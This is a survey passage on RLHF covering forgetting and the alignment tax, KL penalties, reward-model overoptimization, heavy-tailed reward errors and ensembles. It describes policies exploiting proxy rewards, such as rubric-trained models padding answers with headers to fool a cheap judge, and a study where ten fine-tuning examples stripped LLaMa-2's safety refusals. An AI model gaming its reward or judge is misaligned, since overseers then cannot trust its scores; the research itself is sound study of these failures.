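Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran the retraining test on a model trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictitious people. They taught the model to answer questions about these people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

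Zheng and colleagues retrained the model from each checkpoint for one epoch on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy there returned to nearly 100 percent for checkpoints from those first 150 steps, and to 96 percent even for the checkpoint at the end of the new training. So nearly all of the drop came from losing access to facts the model still stored, and at most a few percent of the facts were gone. They call this loss of access *spurious forgetting*.

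They found something similar with safety training. Training LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to give it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100 percent to zero. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent. Ten refusals can hardly have taught the model which requests are harmful, so it must have kept most of that knowledge.

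Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how so many facts can vanish at once and survive. In their simplified model, the network looks up each fact with a key

$$k=\sqrt{c}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-c}\,e$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all facts share, $e$ is specific to one fact, and $c$ sets how much the keys have in common. The network turns the key into an internal state $h$ and reads the answer off that state. When it trains on new facts, the state of an old fact moves at approximately the rate

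$$\dot h=-c\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old states move together. The shift favours the answers that are common in the new data, and the old answers lose out to them, but the old states keep their positions relative to one another. Smaller movements, specific to each fact, also accumulate during training, and these do erase facts, though slowly.

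Palit and colleagues then tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model. They fine-tuned it on new facts and tracked its recall of old facts, which collapsed early in training. Recall later recovered, without further training on the old facts, when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. It never recovered when the new facts followed a pattern, such as which kind of company makes which kind of product. But in both cases the researchers could restore most of the lost facts by removing a single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

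RLHF probably resembles the case with a pattern. It pushes responses to very different prompts toward the same style, and that style keeps earning reward, so training would not push the model to undo the shift. This is an extrapolation from supervised training on facts. If it holds, much of the alignment tax could persist throughout training without the model losing any knowledge.

### Right answers that score as wrong

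*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how RLHF can make a rigid test unreliable. After RL, a model spreads its probability over far fewer responses, so it may hardly ever give any of the answers that a test allows. Bai, Jones and colleagues noticed this when measuring gender bias with sentences such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than plain language models to continue with a gendered word. Comparing the remaining probabilities would have given mostly noise, so they had to rephrase the test.

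*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains a starker example in its results for Vision-R1-7B, a recent open reasoning model that answers questions about images. The model scores 69.46 on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, but 0.00 on AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about science diagrams. Random guessing would score much higher than zero, so the scorer was almost certainly unable to read the model's answers.

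Format can inflate gains in the same way. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 6 percent on ScienceQA, another multiple-choice test. That is also worse than guessing, so much of the improvement to about 60 percent after RL must have come from learning how to present an answer.

However, a misread format can't explain all the benchmark drops in InstructGPT. The 175B policy trained without the pretraining loss scored far below GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation even when solved examples in the prompt showed the exact answer format.

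### Bai and colleagues on model size

The first serious challenge to the idea that RLHF needs a term to protect capabilities came from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, a month after InstructGPT. They trained assistants in seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters, and averaged each one's accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Models with fewer than about 10B parameters scored much worse after RLHF, a drop known as an alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models scored better than before RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did.

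They mixed no pretraining text into RL, and they used a KL penalty so weak that they suspected it was unnecessary. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another wins 52.5 percent of comparisons.

The gains from RLHF seem to come more from making existing abilities easier to use than from adding new ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt removed the RLHF models' advantage, as one would expect if RLHF had mainly taught them to work out what kind of answer is expected. RLHF on ordinary conversations also improved the coding scores of large models that had already trained on code, but adding a couple of code examples to the prompt improved the original 52B model slightly more than RLHF did.

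Large models may still need the pretraining loss. InstructGPT's largest model had 175B parameters, more than three times as many as Bai and colleagues' largest, and without the loss it did much worse on reading comprehension and translation. Bai and colleagues' seven tests covered neither skill, so the two results mostly don't conflict. The exception is HellaSwag, a common-sense test that both teams used. InstructGPT's 175B policy lost about three points on it without the pretraining loss, while Bai and colleagues report gains for their larger models. The training also differed, because InstructGPT's policies went through supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations before RL, whereas Bai and colleagues' policies went through only a step that they compare to prompting.

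The small models' losses may not be due to size alone either. Nearly all the human comparisons were of responses from 52B models, so the reward model had seen little text like a small model's. Training was also less stable at small sizes, and the tests listed the answer choices in the prompt, a format that helped large models and hurt small ones. The experiment does show that RLHF without a pretraining loss need not lower scores on tests of this kind, at least for models with 13B parameters or more.

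### Replay, regularization and averaging in a 3B model

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the remedies directly. The researchers chose OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data are public, and first fine-tuned it on conversations. Most of their RLHF experiments used rejection sampling, in which the model trains on the winners of best-of-n sampling and the updated model then repeats the process.

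They measured the tax against the model just before RLHF, which separates the effect of RLHF from that of earlier fine-tuning. The tests covered common sense (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation fell steadily, while common sense improved at first and then declined. This fits the contrast between InstructGPT and Bai and colleagues' models quite well, because reading and translation again suffered most.

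The remedies included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, restricting training to a small set of added weights, and penalizing changes in the output probabilities. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from simply averaging the model's weights before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-w)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+w\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

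Varying $w$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve from the old model to the new one, and nearly every other method had a larger alignment tax at the same reward. Averaging only the lower layers raised both the reward and the test scores. Lin and colleagues attribute this to features that conversation and the test tasks share in those layers. They also developed a version that uses a different $w$ for each part of the network.

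Replaying pretraining text is the closest counterpart to InstructGPT's pretraining loss. It did worse than model averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues think the replayed sample was too small, at about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

That explanation makes most sense if forgetting erases items one by one, so that replay protects only the items it includes. If forgetting shifts all the old knowledge together, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments, even a small varied sample should reveal the shift and help reverse it. InstructGPT's pretraining loss also used a small fraction of the original text and restored most of the scores, which is evidence for a common shift. The OpenLLaMA result is consistent with some real erasure as well.

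Averaging can't show whether an ability was really lost, because it partly restores the old weights, so even a model that had completely overwritten the ability would regain some of it. The reward in these comparisons is also a reward model's score, so some of the reward that the remedies gave up may have come from exploiting that model. Lin and colleagues did check their layer-by-layer version of averaging on Mistral-7B, using a separate preference model and GPT-4 as judges, and its results held up.

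### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

*RL's Razor* proposes that developers can estimate how much a model is forgetting, without testing everything it used to do, by measuring the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task alone.

The strongest support comes from a toy problem in which a small image classifier learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued training on the digits only, to tell odd from even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different policies were equally accurate, some far from the original model and others very close to it. When the loss of accuracy on clothing was plotted against KL divergence, the results for RL and supervised training lay on a single curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Supervised training on the correct labels calculated to require the smallest divergence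 caused less forgetting than RL did, which suggests that the divergence matters more than the algorithm.

For language models the fit was looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use and tested on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left scores on those benchmarks nearly unchanged, though its objective contained no KL penalty. Supervised training lowered them much more when it reached similar performance on the new task. RL samples the model's own responses and makes the good ones more frequent, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model.

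Chen and colleagues found the same contrast in models of up to 8B parameters. The table gives the average fall in scores on other tasks, in percentage points, after training on each of three tasks. A negative number means the other scores rose.

| New task | Llama 8B, supervised | Llama 8B, RL | Qwen 7B, supervised | Qwen 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
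| General knowledge (MMLU) | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues doubt that KL divergence explains forgetting. Across all their smaller models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, and among supervised runs more divergence sometimes went with less forgetting. When they trained a 1B Llama model on MMLU using answers from a larger model, the divergence was 48.4 and scores on other tasks fell by 28.9 points. When they used the model's own earlier answers instead, the divergence was lower, at 39.3, but those scores fell by 34.6 points. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so part of the scatter may be noise.

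They argue that RL forgets less because it trains on responses from the current policy. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Supervised training avoided most of the forgetting when it used responses generated at the start of each epoch, but not when it used responses generated once from the original model. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, RL moved the part of the policy devoted to the new task and left the rest in place, but it too began to forget when the new task was far from anything the policy already did.

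The two explanations overlap, because training on the model's current responses is one way to keep the divergence small. Neither gives much reason to think the usual KL penalty protects capabilities. Both papers measure the KL divergence with the original model as the first argument, so it increases when the trained model stops giving answers that the original gave. The RLHF penalty changes little in that case. The relation in *RL's Razor* could therefore be right even though a stronger penalty did not fully restore InstructGPT's scores.

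These results also leave open how much of the damage from supervised training is lost access rather than lost capability. After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, the 8B Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, fell from 41.6 percent to 0.0. Two passes over 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have destroyed all of the model's conversational ability. More likely, the model had started to respond to every request as if it were a puzzle. The RL runs used rewards from checkable answers, so they may understate the forgetting in a long run against a learned reward model, which can move the policy further from its starting point.

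### Replay for reasoning models

Phan and colleagues argue that computing a KL penalty on the current task doesn't guarantee that a reasoning model keeps broader knowledge, an objection that already applied to InstructGPT. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and compared this with runs that mixed in general data such as locating objects in pictures and reading text in images. Their method, RECAP, also adjusts the weight of each objective during training, giving more to objectives that are still improving or unstable and less to those that have levelled off, such as the reward for using the right answer format.

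| | Before training | Reasoning only | Plain replay | Replay and KL penalty | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding image regions (LISA) | 65.13 | 57.58 | 65.18 | 65.08 | 67.24 |
| Reading text in images (OCRBench v2) | 39.49 | 38.55 | 38.06 | 39.56 | 39.72 |
| Image understanding (MMBench) | 71.82 | 77.84 | 75.34 | 73.11 | 78.52 |
| Expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | 25.55 | 33.87 | 31.91 | 29.59 | 34.15 |

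Reasoning-only training lowered the model's LISA score by 7.5 points, and replay prevented the whole loss. Scores fell on only one other benchmark, OCRBench v2, by less than a point, and rose on the remaining seven. Plain replay did not help on OCRBench v2, although the mixture included data on reading text.

The comparison doesn't quite test the claim about the KL penalty, because the run with a penalty also replayed general data. Adding the penalty to data replay made almost no difference on LISA and reduced the gains in reasoning. A run with the penalty alone would show whether it could have prevented the fall.

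*Forgetting in Language Models* offers a cleaner comparison, though with a model of only 2M parameters, trained on four tasks in turn, including adding and sorting digits. A KL penalty computed on examples of the earlier tasks prevented forgetting best, and an ordinary next-token loss on the same examples did almost as well. So a KL penalty can protect old abilities very well when it is computed on text that exercises them, which again suggests that the weakness of InstructGPT's penalty was its prompts.

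### Which losses are established

The best-established losses from RLHF are in reading comprehension and translation. They appeared in InstructGPT models of up to 175B parameters and again in OpenLLaMA-3B, which was trained with a different algorithm and different data. In InstructGPT they persisted when the prompt contained solved examples, so the model performs these tasks worse in practice even when a user makes the task clear. The evidence on general knowledge and common sense is mixed. Bai and colleagues found severe losses in models below about 10B parameters and none, on average, in their larger ones, but InstructGPT's 175B policy lost those three points on HellaSwag. The loss on LISA is clear, but it covers only one skill in one 7B model.

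This evidence does not establish that RLHF erases abilities from the weights. The direct evidence of erasure comes from supervised training on facts, in models of about 1B parameters or fewer, where erasure was slow and much smaller than the initial drop in scores. Whether an ability is lost or just hard to access may hardly matter to users, since a model that translates only after careful prompting is a poor translator in either case. It matters more to a developer choosing how to restore the ability. InstructGPT's pretraining loss doubled the training time. If most of the drop comes from lost access, a short round of training on old tasks after RLHF might recover much of the performance with far less training, although it could also undo some of what the model learned from RLHF.

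## Does limiting drift raise the true reward or only stop training sooner?

Developers use the KL penalty mainly to protect the true reward, and penalized runs often finish with a higher gold reward than unpenalized ones. The penalty may lead training to better policies than it would otherwise find, or it may only halt the policy before errors in the proxy reward do much harm. In the second case, a developer could get the same result by ending an unpenalized run earlier.

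### The gold frontier

The *gold frontier* is the highest gold reward reached at each KL distance from the reference model, measured at many points during several runs. A constraint raises the frontier if it produces policies with more gold reward at the same distance. Otherwise, it can only affect which point on the existing frontier training reaches.

Gao and colleagues fitted a law to their RL runs that can illustrate the difference. With illustrative coefficients of 1 and 0.5, gold reward is $d(1-0.5\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. An unpenalized run that continues to 36 nats ends with a gold reward of 0.62, while a penalized run that settles at 9 nats ends with 1.35. But the unpenalized run also had a gold reward of 1.35 when it passed 9 nats, so stopping it there would have worked as well as the penalty. If some other term lowered the second coefficient to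 0.4, gold reward at 9 nats would be 1.68. Stopping the original run early could not achieve this, because its gold reward never exceeds 1.36.

Limiting drift can improve the final score just by stopping training sooner, so the runs have to be compared at equal KL divergence, or the constrained run has to beat an unconstrained one stopped at its best point. These two tests can disagree because KL divergence includes harmless changes of style. A method that changes style a lot can score poorly at a given KL and still reach a higher peak.

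Stopping at the best point also requires knowing where it is, and a developer can't see the gold reward. The penalty may therefore help in practice even if it doesn't change the frontier. A penalized run settles at some distance from the initial policy, so the developer doesn't have to stop it at the right moment. But the developer still has to choose $\beta$, and choosing it well takes much the same information as choosing when to stop.

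*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that researchers commonly compare RL methods at a fixed KL distance. For this question, the comparison is useful only if it measures gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalized policies had more proxy reward at each distance but no more gold reward, so ranking by proxy reward would have wrongly suggested that the penalty improved the policies.

### Heavy-tailed errors

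Limiting KL makes sense if a small drift can do only a little harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and consider how the error is distributed over the reference model's responses.

Let $\bar F(x)$ be the probability that the error exceeds $x$. The error is heavy-tailed if

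$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\bar F(x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

which means that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal errors are light-tailed. An error that exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed.

Now take a high threshold $t$ and change the policy so that it gives responses with an error above $t$ a fraction $c/t$ of the time, leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses as they were. These responses contribute at least $t\times c/t=c$ to the average proxy reward. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

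$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, while the gain stays at $c$ or more. The table gives the cost for $c=10$ under the tail $x^{-3}$ and, for comparison, under the light tail $e^{-x}$:

| Threshold | How often the policy exceeds it | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
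|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy gives an absurdly overrated response once in 100,000 prompts and otherwise behaves like the reference model. This raises its proxy reward by at least 10 at almost zero distance from the reference model. If the true reward is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because a policy that close to the reference model can't gain much true reward. When the proxy reward is light-tailed instead, the same proxy gain requires a distance of nearly 10 nats by this method, and about 7.6 nats at minimum.

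A heavy tail in the reward error would make both early stopping and the penalty fail, since both work only if a small KL divergence is safe. Kwa and colleagues expect a fixed cap on KL to work especially badly, because good answers and exploits then draw on the same limited KL. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy can raise it more by making exploits more extreme and giving up some quality than by exploiting less often.

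The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. In the last row of the table, the reference model produces a response above the threshold with probability $10^{-18}$, so an algorithm that learns from sampled responses would be very unlikely to sample one unless easier exploits led it there. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think it is more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow.

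They then measured the tails of two open reward models, a 1.4B-parameter model and the 7B-parameter Starling. Rewards looked approximately normal for Starling on 16,000 responses sampled from a Llama chat model, and for the smaller model on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous, but a chat model is a much more realistic reference policy than a random one. They also searched for token strings with extreme rewards. Producing the best string they found 1 percent of the time would move the policy more than 13 nats from the Llama model and raise its average reward by only about 0.02.

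The measurements are of rewards, not errors, so a light-tailed reward could in principle be the sum of a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward that cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Still, heavy tails don't seem to be the usual reason gold reward falls.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, and there is no overoptimization for the penalty to prevent. Because gold reward does fall in experiments, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error probably depends on the true reward.

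One of their examples shows how little the errors need to depend on the true reward for this to happen. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get proxy scores with normal noise of standard deviation 2, and all others get a proxy score equal to their true reward. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest scores go almost entirely to responses in the middle range that happened to get large positive noise, so the average true reward of the high scorers stays below 1 however strict the selection. Where errors follow a pattern like this, the result depends on which responses the policy moves toward, and the KL penalty doesn't measure that.

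### How far the comparisons can take the policy

Lambert describes much RLHF research as the study of how to spend a "KL budget", and the size of a sensible budget ought to depend on how much the developer knows about people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues derive such a dependence from a simple model. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards, and the trained policy knows only the results of $M$ comparisons. If it may move at most $K$ nats, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

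$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. Shifting a whole normal distribution raises its mean by $\delta$ with the least KL divergence, $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so $K$ nats allow a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other quantity comes from the limited information in the comparisons. They involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are candidates for the prompt, and they provide no basis for favoring any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

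Drift beyond $\log(1+2pM)$ nats therefore can't earn anything more, and because of the logarithm that limit rises slowly:

| Comparisons relevant to a prompt ($pM$) | Useful budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the budget by only $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. In best-of-n sampling, choosing among ten times as many responses also adds about 2.3 nats, so the rule lets a developer with ten times the data choose from ten times as many responses. The budget is hard to calculate because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, but the increase is 2.3 nats for any $p$ once $pM$ is large.

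This ceiling applies to every policy trained on the same comparisons, whether with a penalty, early stopping or any other auxiliary loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, a term that adds no information about preferences can raise the frontier toward the ceiling but not above it. Real reward models have two advantages that the theorem leaves out. They start from pretrained models that already contain some information about good answers, and similar responses tend to have similar rewards, so a comparison also gives information about responses nobody compared.

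To test the effect of dataset size, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They used a 4B chat model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each.

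For the 0.6B proxies, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. Results were similar for the larger proxies and for a second way of choosing responses, which reweighted the 8,192 responses by the closed-form optimum for a KL penalty. With comparison labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that about a third disagreed with the gold model, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits still explained more than 94 percent of the variation.

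The experiment supports the claim that returns on data are slow, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent of the variation for the 0.6B proxies, and fit slightly better than the predicted form when the labels were noisy. The researchers tested the height of the peak, not whether it moves out by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. Their largest sample corresponds to only 8.0 nats. They trained no policies, so the result doesn't show how much a PPO run would gain.

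### Ensembles with and without a KL penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a KL penalty together with a change to the reward itself. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models (uncertainty-weighted optimization).

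Suppose three such models score an exploit at 3, 2.5 and −0.5, and a good answer at 1, 0.9 and 1.1. The exploit has the higher mean, 1.67 to 1. Using the lowest score instead ranks the good answer first, 0.9 to −0.5, as does subtracting half the variance from the mean, 1 to 0.47. Both methods work only if the models score the exploit differently. If they all overrate flattery because the comparison data favoured it, the ensemble will overrate it too.

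The policy was a 1.4B model, and the gold reward came from a 7B model trained on human preferences. In one set of experiments, the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, roughly how often human raters disagree. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75 percent with noisy labels. KL distance in best-of-n depends only on $n$, the number of responses sampled, and every method went up to 12,500, so the ensembles raised the gold score attainable at the same KL distance of 8.4 nats. The improvement could be smaller against a single reward model stopped at its best $n$.

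In PPO without the penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding the penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, and gold reward was considerably lower.

The results are consistent with the ensemble improving the policy and the penalty only stopping it before the gold score declines, since a weak penalty should be enough when the decline is slight. But they don't establish this, because the main PPO comparison uses, for each method, the penalty that gave the best final gold score, and there is no comparison with an unpenalized run stopped at its peak. The loss at a penalty of 0.2 also needs explaining if a penalty only acts like early stopping, because a run that stops at its peak should lose nothing. Perhaps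 a penalty that strong made the policy settle well short of the peak.

### Length corrections in direct alignment

A term can also move the frontier without eliminating overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of preference data. They trained models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

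Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased for all three methods, although the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Runs with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for RL fitted the relation between distance and win rate surprisingly well. This suggests that distance matters more than the $\beta$ used to reach it, as expected if $\beta$ mostly selects a point on the curve. A parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit is not strong evidence for the formula.

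DPO tends to make responses longer, because people's preferences in the training data often favour length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues therefore tried an existing correction that adds a term for length to the objective. The corrected 2.8B model had higher win rates than ordinary DPO once the judgments were adjusted for length, but did worse when the KL budget was small. Its win rate still rose and then fell, so length was evidently only one of the features the model could exploit. The researchers think the correction may even have made overoptimization worse.

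For each model, they also measured how well response length predicted the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, which is DPO's implicit reward up to a factor. Length predicted it better in smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features that separate good from bad answers. If so, limiting drift could reduce the total but make the remaining drift worse, because more of it would follow simple features such as length.

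### What has moved the frontier in later experiments

Later work mostly addresses the early-stopping result indirectly. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) comes closest. It reweights the data used by DPO-like methods and scores the summaries with a gold reward model. The ordinary methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. With a weak KL constraint, the reweighted method kept the policy close to the reference and avoided the decline, an effect the paper likens to early stopping. With a stronger constraint, it drifted further than the other methods but still did better, so it didn't simply stop sooner in every case.

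*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that KL penalties of several strengths kept gold reward rising only while the policy was close to its starting point. Restricting the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data kept gold reward rising at greater distances. The explanation is that the region within a given KL distance has a different shape from the region where the reward model is accurate, so a KL limit tight enough to stay inside the accurate region leaves out much of it.

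Correcting the reward model is another way of getting further. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pause training every 100,000 samples and retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ the weight is

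$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that wrote the responses. The method needs no new labels. A 1B model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, according to an 8B gold model, against 62.9 percent for ordinary PPO. The researchers then varied $\beta$ in ordinary PPO to see whether a better-chosen penalty would close the gap. It helped, but no value reached the corrected method's gold reward, either at a given KL distance or at its best. This is the right test, although it rests on one random seed.

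It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. The raw weights vary so much that the researchers raise them to the power 0.001, which leaves most of them close to 1. The method also changes the KL penalty by making the current policy the new reference model after each stage. In another single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, about two thirds of the full method's improvement. This fits the earlier results on reference resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that more steps between resets gave more gold reward at a given distance.

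Moving the reference doesn't always make the penalty work. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of continued RL training, used the best policy so far as the reference and applied the penalty in the phase where overoptimization appears. The penalty failed even at a weight of 1.0. The researchers' explanation is that such a strong penalty acts on all deviations alike.

New comparisons have the most direct effect. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole RLHF procedure four times with a 410M policy. In each round they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, and restarted the policy from the supervised model. The KL penalty had the same very small weight throughout, so it can't explain any difference between rounds.

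Gold reward at a given distance rose with each round, though by less each time, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such distances, though some overoptimization remained. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead of restarting, a policy that had overoptimized early generally failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Limiting drift in the first rounds may therefore be useful even if it doesn't raise the gold reward reached at a given distance.

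These runs also show that Aouad and colleagues' budget is no guide to when PPO should stop. Their formula allows at most 7.6 nats for a thousand comparisons, but the first round didn't collapse until about 200 nats. The formula assumes that every nat of drift goes toward choosing better responses, whereas PPO also changes much else about the policy.

### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers reportedly leave out the KL penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers. People usually cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models. Their choice might seem to confirm that the penalty never had much effect.

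There are good reasons to omit the penalty on drift when a program grades answers by comparing them with known solutions. The program is as accurate on unusual responses as on ordinary ones, so the policy doesn't become harder to grade as it drifts. Learning to reason at length may require a large drift, which a penalty would limit. A reward of 0 or 1 also can't have heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to rule out the failure they describe, though they warn that capping a learned reward can introduce errors of its own. Judging by the results in *RL's Razor*, omitting the penalty doesn't seem to cause much forgetting either.

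These reasons don't apply to a learned reward model, which is most accurate near the text it was trained on. In the gradient regularization paper's mathematics runs, a KL penalty didn't help when a program checked the answers, but it kept the 1.5B model's accuracy from collapsing when a language model graded them. The penalized model also finished well above its starting accuracy, so the penalty did more than preserve that starting accuracy. The reported final scores don't show whether the penalty led to a better policy or only stopped a good one from getting worse. To tell, we would need to know whether the unpenalized run was just as accurate at some point before it collapsed.

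## Do capability benchmarks register reward exploitation?

An auxiliary loss that restores benchmark scores hides exploitation, in the strong sense, only if exploitation would otherwise have lowered the scores and the developers would have taken the drop as a sign of exploitation. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by training with and without an auxiliary loss and tracking both exploitation and benchmark scores. But people have looked at outside tests in several cases where a policy apparently exploited its reward. The scores fell in some cases and stayed level or rose in others.

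### Rubric rewards under two judges

Benchmark scores fell clearly in experiments with rubric rewards. For tasks without checkable answers, such as giving medical advice, developers can write a list of criteria for each prompt, like giving the right age range or being well organized. A language model then judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

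Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies this way with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they gave the policy prompts from an outside benchmark and graded each response twice. The proxy score came from the training judge, and the gold score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about twenty times as much to use.

An 8B policy trained on medical questions was tested on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Its gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising and reached 72 percent. The gap between the two widened from 29 points to as much as 44. Another 8B policy, trained on science questions, was tested on the 368 ResearchQA questions that did not occur in training. Its gold score peaked at 67.5 percent near step 200 and fell to about 46 percent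 by step 600.

Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but add little content. Every late response from the science policy reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of its decline in performance. At step 600, the training judge accepted 89.5 percent of the science criteria, while the gold judge accepted 46.0 percent. Nearly all their disagreements were over criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected.

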